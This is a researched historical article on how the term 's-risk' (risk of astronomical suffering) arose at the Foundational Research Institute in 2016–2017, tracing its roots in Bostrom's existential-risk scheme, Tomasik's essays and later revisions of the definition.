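# How the Term "S-Risk" Was Introduced at the Foundational Research Institute, 2016–2017

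## What was the Foundational Research Institute, and what did "existential risk" mean before 2016?

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The Foundational Research Institute, a small research group with Swiss roots, brought the term into use with an essay in September 2016, a conference talk in June 2017 and a journal paper later that year. The group edited several of its early texts in 2019, so the wording now online sometimes differs from the original. The institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It now works on worst-case outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly by studying how AI systems might bargain with one another and how language models come to adopt harmful personas.

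The word "s-risk" follows the pattern of "x-risk", the common abbreviation of "existential risk". The older term already had a definition and a diagram, and it had a following in the effective altruism movement, which the institute was part of.

### Effective altruism and its three criteria

Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and careful reasoning, how to help others as much as they can, and then to act on the answer. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the centre's mission is to build a worldwide community of effective altruists. They disagree about where to put their effort, so some give to global health charities, some work for animals, and others try to influence the distant future.

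To compare such different causes they commonly use three criteria. Scale is the size of the problem. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it, and neglectedness is how little effort it already receives. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the institute from 2016 to 2018, discussed the scheme in a 2017 post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists with a summary. The criteria together stand in for expected value, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. With suitably idealised definitions the link is exact, because the units cancel:

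good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $100,000 increases the resources behind a $1 million cause by 10 per cent, but those behind a $1 billion cause by only 0.01 per cent. Oesterheld doubted that people usually multiply the factors together. In practice the criteria serve as a rule of thumb, and a cause can score very high on scale and still be a poor choice if nobody can do anything about it.

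### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, had by then supplied the standard account of the largest-scale problems. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The more familiar half of the definition, annihilation, covers nuclear war, an engineered virus or an asteroid, if any of these left no intelligent life behind. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes more than the human species, and Bostrom did not think it would be a disaster in itself if humans one day turned into something else.

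The half of Bostrom's definition about curtailed potential covers futures in which somebody survives. He sorted existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", and only the bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into the much more capable "posthuman" form he hoped for, perhaps because a world government has permanently frozen technology. In a shriek, a posthuman world arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is a slow decline in which evolution or competition wears away the things people value. Superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, appears on his list twice. A badly programmed one might kill everyone (a bang) or take over and pursue faulty goals (a shriek).

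Bostrom's 2002 scheme has no separate category for suffering, though it touches on the subject. One of the shrieks is a world ruled by a single mind that has been copied from a brain to a computer and has made itself superhumanly intelligent. Bostrom remarked in passing that a world built to that mind's preferences could, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless". He also conceded that counting the bangs as disasters assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. If not existing were better, he wrote, voluntary collective extinction should not count as an existential disaster. The scheme can therefore include a future full of misery, but it groups that future with ones that are merely disappointing.

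### The grid of scope and severity

Bostrom introduced the definition with a grid. One axis is scope, the size of the group at risk. The other, which he first called "intensity" and later "severity", is how badly each member of the group would fare. In the 2002 version, scope is personal, local or global, and intensity is endurable or terminal. The personal examples are a stolen car (endurable) and a fatal car crash (terminal), and the local ones are a recession in one country (endurable) and genocide (terminal). At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and an X marks the terminal cell as existential risk.

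Bostrom's distinction between "terminal" and "endurable" risks depends mostly on whether the damage is permanent. His examples of terminal harm include some that people survive, such as permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a people. A Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would be endurable, though severe, because humanity could eventually recover.

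Eleven years later, Bostrom published a finer grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He split the long-term future into two scopes, "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations). He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which covers death and any permanent, drastic loss of quality of life.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing | (Hellish) |
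|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(Cosmic)** | | | | |
| **Pan-generational** | One Picasso painting destroyed | Cultural heritage destroyed | X: existential risk | |
| **Trans-generational** | One beetle species lost | Dark age | Ageing | |
| **Global** | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny | |
| **Local** | One extra vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide | |
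| **Personal** | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash | |

The labels "cosmic" and "hellish" are also in brackets in the original. Bostrom explained them in an endnote. A risk of cosmic scope would destroy the potential of the whole reachable part of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Hellish severity allows for theories of value on which some states are much worse than death or nonexistence, and his example is a horrible incurable disease. He said the article would not explore either possibility. Three years before the institute's essay, the most cited diagram of existential risk therefore had an empty corner for outcomes worse than extinction. Max Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, later assigned the new term to that corner. Bostrom's X also covers risks of *at least* crushing severity and *at least* pan-generational scope, so the corner falls within existential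 risk. However, his "cosmic" is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns the loss of future minds and not a universe crowded with suffering ones.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also renamed the kinds of existential risk: human extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realisation" (humanity gains mature technology but uses it poorly) and "subsequent ruination" (a good start that later goes irreparably wrong). He noted that most discussion until then had dealt only with extinction. His examples of flawed realisation mainly involve missing value, such as a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, or minds far less happy than they could have been. The closest he comes to describing a future dominated by suffering is a miserable remnant of humanity in a wrecked ecosystem.

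Effective altruists took notice of existential risk largely because so many future lives are at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, it could support about 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The figures become vastly larger if they include space settlement and minds running on computers. Bostrom had made a similar argument in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, and Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* records its later influence in the movement. He drew a rule of thumb from the arithmetic, "maxipok", which says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

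All of this depends on his openly stated premise that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up. Someone who expects the future to contain a great deal of suffering, and doubts that happiness elsewhere makes up for it, will be much less enthusiastic about the same large numbers.

### The institute and its people

The Foundational Research Institute began in July 2013 without a budget. Volunteers did all of the first year's work, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, and the institute spent $28,422 in 2014. Brian Tomasik, then a software engineer at Microsoft, had been writing online about reducing suffering since 2006, including suffering in the far future. On 11 July 2013 he opened a Facebook poll to find a name for the new organisation, as Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* records, and in October he left Microsoft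 to do research. Tomasik describes himself as a co-founder who raised the institute's entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* lists Jonas Vollmer as another co-founder; he later became its co-executive director.

For most of its history the institute was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity in Basel whose charter commits it to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. In November 2015 the foundation took over the work of an older Basel association, GBS Switzerland. That association and a sister body had been paying the institute's costs, which the foundation puts at 72,261 Swiss francs for 2015, or 6.5 per cent of the three organisations' combined spending. In 2016 the foundation assigned the institute 438,622 francs, half of the donations it was free to allocate. The essay on s-risks appeared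 that year, as the institute went from a volunteer project to one of the foundation's main commitments. The institute's work moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the foundation ceased operations in 2025.

From the start, the institute's subjects included artificial sentience, the capacity of a computer program or other artefact to have experiences, including suffering. A 2013 dialogue in the list kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk is about whether processes running inside a future superintelligence might deserve moral concern. A 2014 piece covers the same question for programs that learn from reward and punishment. Other early essays dealt with compromise between people with different values and the danger of an AI arms race.

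Four people wrote the texts that introduced s-risks. David Althaus, who has served as president of the foundation's board, and Lukas Gloor wrote the 2016 essay. Daniel gave the 2017 talk as the institute's representative and now sits on its board of trustees. Kaj Sotala wrote the 2017 journal paper with Gloor; in 2015 he had received one of the first AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit. Tomasik helped found the institute, raised money for it in its early years and supplied much of the earlier writing on which the others could build, but he wrote none of the three texts.

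### Suffering-focused ethics and negative utilitarianism

On 26 August 2016, shortly before the s-risk essay, the institute published a statement of its moral outlook, *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016). It defines suffering-focused ethics as all moral views that "place primary or particular importance on the prevention of suffering". Most of these views are pluralistic, meaning that they allow other things to matter too. The August 2019 revision of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) still contains this definition. It offers four supporting intuitions, but its case does not depend on the reader sharing all of them.

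One view is that making existing beings happy matters more than creating happy beings. Suppose a traveller can either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or rescue a thousand miserable beings on another planet. Many people would rescue the thousand first.

Another concerns a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would choose death however long the bliss lasted, while others would accept the torture. Philosophers and effective altruists use the term "exchange rate" for the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. For those who would always choose death, no rate is high enough. Gloor replies that a choice made for oneself does not settle what one may impose on someone else, and that the person in the middle of the torture would almost certainly want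 it to stop.

The remaining two intuitions count against valuing extra happiness highly. In the first, a thousand monks are meditating contentedly in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and a harmless gas could make them euphoric first. Releasing it seems kind but hardly urgent, which suggests that contentment may already be as good as an experience needs to be. The second is that many people who would like to see a perfectly happy civilisation grow would not make it a billion times larger if that meant some strong suffering in every life. They appear to value additional happiness less as the total grows, but few would say that additional miserable lives matter less because there are already many.

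These intuitions are common, but building a theory on them is hard, according to the essay's own notes. If adding a happy child to the world is morally neutral, then adding a very happy child is no better than adding a barely happy one, which seems wrong. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has defended the opposing view, that the reasons for and against creating lives are symmetrical.

Negative utilitarianism, the strictest member of this family, judges actions only by the suffering they involve, whereas ordinary utilitarianism judges them by total happiness minus suffering. Taken literally, the negative version implies that no amount of joy could justify a pinprick, and that a painless end to all life would be no loss. Among the softer variants is a "threshold" version, which holds that only suffering beyond a certain intensity is impossible to outweigh. Gloor mentions it as one of several views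 that fit the torture intuition. A pluralist can reject all of these views, believe that killing is wrong and that a flourishing future is worth having, and still put the prevention of extreme suffering first. The 2019 text commits the institute to that broader outlook, and to pursuing it non-violently and in cooperation with people whose values differ.

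## Who introduced the term "s-risk", and when?

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor introduced the short form "s-risk" in their September 2016 essay. Brian Tomasik had already worked out the idea in some detail by 2013. The longer phrase, "risks of astronomical future suffering", comes from the title of an essay by Tomasik on the institute's website.

### Tomasik's list of bad futures

On 13 December 2011 Tomasik posted a short list of futures that would contain a lot of suffering on an online forum for utilitarians, in reply to a request from Robert Wiblin, another effective altruist. First, humans might carry animal life to other planets and so multiply the suffering of wild animals many times over. People with enormous computing power might also simulate human history, including its death camps, or simulate evolving creatures that can feel the terror of being eaten. Or an advanced AI might depend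 on huge numbers of small learning programs that resemble the pain systems of the human brain closely enough to suffer. Tomasik credited these "suffering subroutines" to Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote about the far future. Tomasik meant the list to get readers thinking and did not claim that these futures were the most likely.

A year later Tomasik added an argument addressed to people who work to prevent human extinction. If humanity survives, he wrote, human values will probably not control the future. Competition will probably produce something alien to them, which could cause "astronomical amounts of suffering", so preventing extinction might do harm. He also noted that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. By that definition, he wrote, he was trying to reduce existential risk too, by improving the future rather than by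 making extinction less likely. He made this connection with existential risk almost four years before the short form appeared.

Shulman posted a long rebuttal on 8 December 2012. Tomasik replied the same day that most of it would not persuade anyone who weighed suffering against happiness as he did. He would want thousands of years of happy life in return for one minute of burning at the stake. He conceded that Shulman had made him think the future was more likely to be good by the standards of people who mind such pain less.

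Tomasik (2011) reworked this material into an essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He put the probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent, slightly below the 75 per cent he had given on the forum in March 2013. The estimate does not count happiness. His main reason was that most ways colonisation could reduce suffering have a counterpart that would increase it. For instance, humans might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, and humans could also spread animals from Earth. Life on a planet also uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless suffering among them was extremely rare.

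He put numbers on one counter-argument, which is that aliens might settle this region of the universe if humans did not, and might be crueller. Suppose that alien colonisation causes 1 unit of suffering, and colonisation guided by human values only 0.5. Suppose also that there is an even chance of humans losing control to competition or a rogue AI, with results as bad as the aliens'. The expected suffering from Earth-based colonisation is then

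0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If humans stay at home, the expected suffering is P × 1, where P is the probability that aliens come instead. Colonising is better only if P is above 0.75, and Tomasik thought such a high figure was hard to defend. He admitted that other inputs could reverse the answer, so he remained unsure whether colonisation would be good or bad on balance.

He nevertheless advised against trying to stop it, because somebody would probably go ahead anyway, and those who did would end up with most of the power. He thought people worried about suffering should offer to let others pursue their hopes for space in exchange for stronger safeguards. He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies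 were never the first to exploit the other player. Shulman had urged this cooperative approach on Tomasik, who resisted it at first but later accepted it. The essay's general advice is to make a spacefaring future more humane if it happens, but not to work to ensure that it happens.

### When the longer phrase appeared

The essay is hard to date to a single year. Tomasik notes that he first wrote it in December 2011, made major updates in December 2012 and in March and October 2013, and last updated it in July 2019. Althaus and Gloor cite it as a work of 2013. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it twice, as Tomasik (2011) and as Tomasik (2015), the latter dated 9 April 2015. The 2011 and 2013 dates correspond to the first draft and the last major revision. The 2015 date may be when the institute issued the essay in a new form.

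The date of the title matters more here, because the title contains the phrase. Tomasik was writing about "astronomical suffering" on the forum by March 2013. The institute did not exist until that July, so it cannot have published the essay before then. By the summer of 2016, the essay's web address included the full title, as Gloor's link to it in a report shows. The phrase therefore predates the September 2016 essay, but it is unclear by how long.

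Tomasik did not use the short form "s-risk" in the forum post or in his essay, even after the essay's 2019 update, when the term had been in public use for nearly three years. He wrote about amounts of suffering and how they might come about, but did not define a class of risks. The phrase in his title is more a description than a technical term.

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) shows how the institute wrote about the subject just before the short form appeared. The report never uses "s-risk". Its abstract refers to "risks of astronomical disvalue", which is broader than suffering because it can include other bad things. "Risks of astronomical suffering" appears once, where Gloor asks whether such risks would fall if AI systems were "corrigible", or open to correction by people. The report is dated June 2016, but it links to a blog post of 8 July, so the surviving version must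 be from that day or later.

Gloor credited Tomasik with the report's central idea and thanked Althaus, Max Daniel and Kaj Sotala for comments or contributions. Everyone who later wrote the three texts that introduced s-risks had thus worked on this report, which covered the same subject but did not use the term. This suggests that the short form was not yet in regular use at the institute, but the evidence is weak because people often keep office shorthand out of formal reports.

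### Two accounts of who coined the term

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's current version of *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor distinguish "suffering risks" from existential risks and shorten the new name to "s-risks". A footnote refers the reader to Tomasik, "who essentially coined the term". Later citations date the essay to 14 September 2016, which is consistent with a footnote that quotes another organisation's mission statement as it stood on 9 September.

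Althaus seems to have given a different account in 2017, after Daniel's talk had reached LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about AI. He commented there that the 2016 article had "introduced the term 's-risk'".

Both statements can be true, because they are about different words. The footnote is attached to "suffering risks" and cites Tomasik's "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering". Tomasik had not used the exact phrase "suffering risk", which is presumably why the footnote says "essentially". Althaus's comment was about the abbreviation. He and Gloor took a subject Tomasik had already described, defined it as a category of risk and gave it a name people could use alongside "x-risk". They also kept much of his advice. Their summary recommends improving the quality of the future over "focusing exclusively on ensuring that there will be a future", which is very close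 to Tomasik's recommendation.

Neither account shows that Tomasik was the first person to imagine such futures. In the same LessWrong discussion, another reader traced the concept to his 2011 list but also mentioned Iain Banks's 2010 novel *Surface Detail*. The novel features a war over simulated hells built to punish the copied minds of sinners.

The institute also edited the essay after publication. The current version gives August 2019 as the date of the last edit, but it uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which the institute adopted only in March 2020, so someone must have changed at least the name after August 2019. A word in the current version may therefore not have been there in September 2016.

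There is other evidence for the short form. Timelines, whose compiler consulted the essay in February 2018, notes that it "seems to already mention s-risks". Stafforini's bibliography, which lists the essay as Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, apparently preserves an older summary. That summary has "risks of astronomical suffering" where the current one has "risks of cosmically significant amounts of suffering", but both include "s-risks". Together with Althaus's comment and a LessWrong post from October 2016, this makes it very likely that the original essay contained the abbreviation. There is no comparable evidence that it contained the footnote about Tomasik, which the institute may have added later.

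Private use before publication is harder to rule out. Anyone who knew "x-risk" could easily have come up with "s-risk", and staff at the institute may have used it for months before publishing it. Gloor's report is slight evidence against this, but no dated letter, draft or message settles the matter. Althaus and Gloor both signed the essay, so it is also unclear which of them thought of the abbreviation, or whether a colleague suggested it.

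### The term reaches LessWrong

On 14 October 2016, a month after the essay came out, a LessWrong user posted a link to it with "S-Risks" in the title. This is the earliest known use of the short form outside the institute's website, and any later edits the institute made to its text do not affect this evidence.

The post drew four comments. One reader asked whether suffering might be simpler than happiness, unit for unit, in which case one would expect the universe to contain more of it, all else being equal. Another doubted that simplicity would matter much, since beings that can feel either will generally try to be happy. Another reply was that complexity and frequency may be only weakly linked if most of the minds that matter morally exist because an intelligent being decided to create them. Such a being might still have a reason to create pain, however, because pain is a strong motivator.

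The term attracted much more attention the following summer. Sotala posted Daniel's talk on 20 June 2017, and the post, listed on LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, received 106 comments. One was Althaus's remark about the earlier article. He thought the article and the talk had similar content, and he asked whether the person he was answering had missed the article or whether it had "(catastrophically)" failed to explain the concept. The term had been in print since September but was evidently still unfamiliar, even on a site where many readers already knew about existential risk.

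LessWrong's wiki also gained an entry, *Suffering risk*, some months after the October post. An early version links to an introductory talk by the institute, so it dates from mid-2017 or later. It gives the essay's title as "A Neglected Global Priority", though the institute had dropped "Global" from the title on its own page by early 2018. The editors listed Tomasik's essay and Gloor's report as further reading, although neither author had used the term in them.

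### "Hyper-existential catastrophe"

The footnote that credits Tomasik also mentions another term, "hyper-existential catastrophe", and says that Bostrom had used it. This almost certainly refers to Bostrom (2014), *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk he gave on 9 July 2014 at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. While explaining his maxipok rule, Bostrom gave a case in which it would fail. If there were a large risk of a "hyper existential catastrophe like some hell scenario", he said, it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make that scenario less likely. He did not define the term and moved on to other exceptions.

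The name is thus two years older than "s-risk", and others later defined it. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He called a hyperexistential risk a "fate worse than death", meaning any AGI whose results would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposed that engineers choose designs very unlike any that could lead to such a result. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* instead uses a name that recalls the "hellish" column in Bostrom's 2013 grid. It defines such a catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

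Yudkowsky's definition depends on a comparison with extinction, while an s-risk depends on the amount of suffering, so an outcome can meet one definition without meeting the other. "Negative value" is also broader than suffering, because someone might consider a future terrible because of its injustice or degradation even if few people in it were in pain.

Editors of the LessWrong wiki changed their minds about how s-risks and hyperexistential risks overlap. In one version of the s-risk entry, they left open whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk, but stated that some s-risks are not hyperexistential. Their example was a universe filled with mildly unhappy experiences, which would be an s-risk but very probably not a fate worse than death. A later version defines s-risks by "intense" suffering, which excludes that example, and suggests that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential.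 This does not fit the 2016 essay, in which Althaus and Gloor allowed for futures that contain vast amounts of both suffering and happiness. Many people would prefer such a future to extinction, so for them it would be an s-risk but not worse than death.

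## What counted as an s-risk, and was it a kind of existential risk?

In a September 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor defined s-risks as events that would cause "suffering on an astronomical scale", an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The institute later removed this sentence from the essay, but another writer had quoted it in 2017.

The benchmark for an s-risk is all the suffering of people and animals on Earth so far. Nobody knows how much that is, but a rough idea is enough because the futures that worried the institute would contain far more. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a tiny fraction of so many minds had miserable lives, their suffering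 would easily exceed the benchmark.

Under this wording, only the total amount of suffering matters, not how badly any one individual suffers, how long the suffering lasts, or how much happiness there is elsewhere.

### "Severe" and "involuntary"

The wording changed several times:

| Text | Kind of suffering | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, 2016 original | Any | Vastly more than all suffering on Earth so far |
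| Talk, written notes (2017) | Severe | Vastly more than all suffering on Earth so far |
| Talk, as spoken (2017) | Severe and involuntary | More than all suffering on Earth so far |
| Journal paper (2017) | Severe | Vastly more than all suffering on Earth so far |
| Essay, current text | Any | "Cosmically significant", relative to expected future suffering |

In the notes for his talk, Daniel defined an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale" and kept the comparison with Earth. He also borrowed the opening of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, "One where an adverse outcome would". By "severe" he meant roughly as bad as the suffering of a factory-farmed hen in a battery cage, whose life many people think is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence.

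The extra word "severe" makes a large difference. Imagine a happy civilisation of 10³⁵ people who each have one headache in their lives. Suppose, for illustration, that all the suffering in Earth's history is equivalent to 10³⁰ headaches. The civilisation's headaches add up to 100,000 times as much, so this near-utopia contains enough suffering for an s-risk under the 2016 wording. Adding "severe" excludes it, but not a civilisation of the same size in which one person in ten billion is tortured, because that still means 10²⁵ victims.

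The word "involuntary" appears only in the spoken version. In the transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel described s-risks as risks of "severe involuntary suffering on a cosmic scale". The word excludes pain that people accept for a purpose, such as a marathon runner's. A questioner asked about beings who have mostly bad experiences but would still rather exist. Daniel replied that there would often be practical reasons to respect that preference, though he found it implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than not existing. He did not explain whether such a being's suffering would count as involuntary.

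The institute did not keep the word "involuntary". *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni's current introduction to the subject for the Center on Long-Term Risk, states that involuntariness is not essential to the definition, but it concentrates on involuntary suffering because fewer people dispute that it is bad.

In their paper, Sotala and Gloor described the suffering as "severe" but left out the word "involuntary". They also sorted bad futures by how the suffering compares with the happiness. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population suffers hellishly at some point, and this adds up to far more than all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", at some point, people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", the same is true across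 everyone who will ever live. A single future can fit more than one of these descriptions.

They illustrated the idea with a simple scoring system. A mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a person who never exists as 0. If the sum is negative, the outcome is worse than nobody existing. An outcome with astronomical suffering can still have a hugely positive score, which is why it is hard to classify every s-risk as an existential risk.

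### From a contrast to a subclass

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's current text of the 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor call Bostrom's definition of existential risk "unfortunate" because it "lumps together" events that lead to vast suffering and events that lead to extinction or unfulfilled potential. They want to distinguish suffering risks from existential risks, which they describe here as risks of "'mere' extinction or failed potential". This contrast was very probably in the original essay, because the sentence that builds on it has the footnote with the mission statement from September 2016.

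The complaint that Bostrom's definition lumps s-risks in with other risks makes sense only if the definition already covers some s-risks. Althaus and Gloor therefore accepted that s-risks and existential risks overlap under his definition. They wanted a separate name for the part that involved vast suffering, and they also gave an example of an s-risk that they thought fell outside Bostrom's definition.

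Nine months later Daniel instead introduced s-risks as "a subclass of the more familiar existential risks", quoting the same definition from Bostrom without criticising it. On this account extinction risks are another subclass, and s-risks differ from them by adding terrible experiences to the future instead of only removing good ones.

In his written notes, Daniel concedes that some s-risks may not be existential risks, depending on how one understands "curtail its potential". This qualification is missing from the transcript. The same passage mentions an update in June 2019, so he may have added the qualification two years after the talk.

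Sotala and Gloor made a more cautious claim than the one in the spoken talk. They described futures with negative value as "the worst category of existential risks", but also discussed less severe suffering outcomes, which might not be worse than extinction under some value systems.

The editors of LessWrong's wiki moved from a partial claim to a general one. An early version of the entry, preserved in the edit history on LessWrong, stated that "many s-risks" could be considered a form of existential risk. The editors later dropped "many" and called s-risks in general an example of existential risk. The current entry on LessWrong, last edited in April 2021, divides existential risks into four groups:

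| | Humanity dies out | Humanity does not die out |
|---|---|---|
| **S-risk** | A misaligned AGI kills all humans and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | A misaligned AGI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **Not an s-risk** | A misaligned AGI kills all humans | A misaligned AGI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but does not cause immense suffering |

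A "misaligned" AGI pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the top left cell, the suffering comes after humans are gone, so extinction does not rule out suffering. However, every cell contains an existential risk, so the table has no place for an s-risk that leaves humanity's potential more or less intact. Althaus and Gloor had described such a risk in their essay.

### Two futures that test the claim

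The Center on Long-Term Risk's text gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. It classifies this event as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

The unhappy beings make up about one in ten billion of the population. With Sotala and Gloor's scoring, this future is worth

10³⁵ − 10²⁵

If the extra beings had been happy, it would have been worth

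10³⁵ + 10²⁵

The difference is 2 × 10²⁵, or about two parts in ten billion of the total. Althaus and Gloor admit in a footnote that the future falls short of its potential in this "rather weak sense". But Bostrom's definition requires a drastic loss, and this one seems far too small to qualify. So, on ordinary assumptions about value, some s-risks are not existential risks.

Daniel gives a different case in his notes, a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. If both parts are equally crowded, and each happy being counts as +1 and each suffering being as −1, then every four beings have a total value of 3 − 1 = 2. The maximum is 4, so the universe loses half its possible value, which looks fairly drastic.

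Daniel wrote that anyone who regards the quarter-suffering universe as humanity's full potential must think that its happiness outweighs its suffering and that a much better universe was not possible, for instance because the happy part somehow depends on the unhappy part. Without that second assumption, this universe fits Bostrom's definition quite well and is a weaker counterexample than the one in the essay.

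Both verdicts depend on how many happy lives it takes to outweigh an unhappy one. Someone who requires more than three would prefer an empty universe to Daniel's, but they would have to require more than ten billion to reject the essay's future on the same grounds. Some people think no number is enough. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), an EA Forum post, notes that on a sufficiently suffering-focused theory, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. The claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks is therefore safest on the strictest suffering-focused views and weakest on ordinary utilitarian ones.

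Bostrom's definition of an existential risk requires permanent damage, but no definition of an s-risk does. Suppose a civilisation spreads through the galaxy, causes immense suffering for ten thousand years, then stops and flourishes for a billion. Those ten thousand years could easily contain far more severe suffering than Earth's whole history, but Bostrom's definition would not count them as an existential catastrophe, because the civilisation recovered. Sotala and Gloor's categories allow for such a case, since a net suffering outcome needs to hold only "at some point in time".

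According to *Venn diagrams*, people are mistaken when they treat s-risks as entirely distinct from existential risks or as a subset of them. One of its examples of overlap is a stable world dictatorship that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations. The post also mentions a more speculative possibility, that human extinction might itself be a catastrophe of suffering if huge numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe and humans could one day help them.

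S-risks and existential risks overlap. Many s-risks are existential risks in Bostrom's sense, including nearly all the scenarios that the institute discussed as cases of AI gone wrong. But s-risks are defined by an amount of suffering and existential risks by a loss of potential, and a large amount of suffering does not always mean a large loss of potential.

### The replacement definition

The institute eventually dropped the comparison with Earth's history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current text defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering.

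"Expected" has the same sense as in "expected value", so it covers every possible future, not only the most likely one. The institute added that it counts only "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. Without this restriction, a great deal of unreachable suffering in distant galaxies could make every event humans can influence look insignificant.

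The new definition almost certainly dates from March 2020 or later, although the essay's page gives August 2019 as the date of its last edit. *Venn diagrams* notes that the institute repeated the old definition in December 2019 and warned that it might update it "in the near future". When staff announced the new wording, they were already using the name Center on Long-Term Risk.

The revision was incomplete. The institute changed the essay's summary to match, but "astronomical suffering" remains in the title and in several later passages. Daniel's notes now begin with the new definition but still include his 2017 definition further down.

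### Why the institute changed it

In December 2019, a reader of the institute's research plans raised a borderline case for the old test. In this future, familiar from 1950s science fiction, a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and makes each rather like Earth. If every planet has as much suffering as Earth has now, enough planets together will meet the test for an s-risk. The reader was not convinced that this future would fall below Bostrom's standard of an "OK outcome". A researcher replied that the definition was under discussion and might change soon.

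In a 2022 comment on *Venn diagrams*, after he had left the organisation, Gloor gave two reasons for the change. The old definition could apply to a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then". Calling this an s-risk might suggest that someone ought to prevent the whole future, which the institute had never meant. Gloor and his colleagues had received a lot of feedback over the years that this was off-putting.

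He was also worried that the old definition made s-risks seem unimportant, because it included events that would not be a sensible priority even for people strongly focused on suffering. Suppose that the future will contain about 10³⁰ unhappy beings in any case, and that some event would add another 10²⁵. About 10¹¹ people have ever been born, so the event would create a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every human in history. The 2016 test would count it as an s-risk. But it would increase the total by only

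10²⁵ ÷ 10³⁰ = 10⁻⁵

or a hundred-thousandth. Someone who could reduce the rest of the suffering by just 1 per cent would spare 10²⁸ beings, a thousand times as many as by preventing the event. Under the new definition the event does not seem to be an s-risk at all.

Gloor thought that s-risks in the new sense were unlikely to be a "rounding error" for most people who prioritize the long-term future, except perhaps those who would accept an even trade between utopia and dystopia. He acknowledged that s-risks could still be negligible in practice for views without a strong focus on suffering, if very bad futures are extremely improbable or nobody can find a promising way to prevent them.

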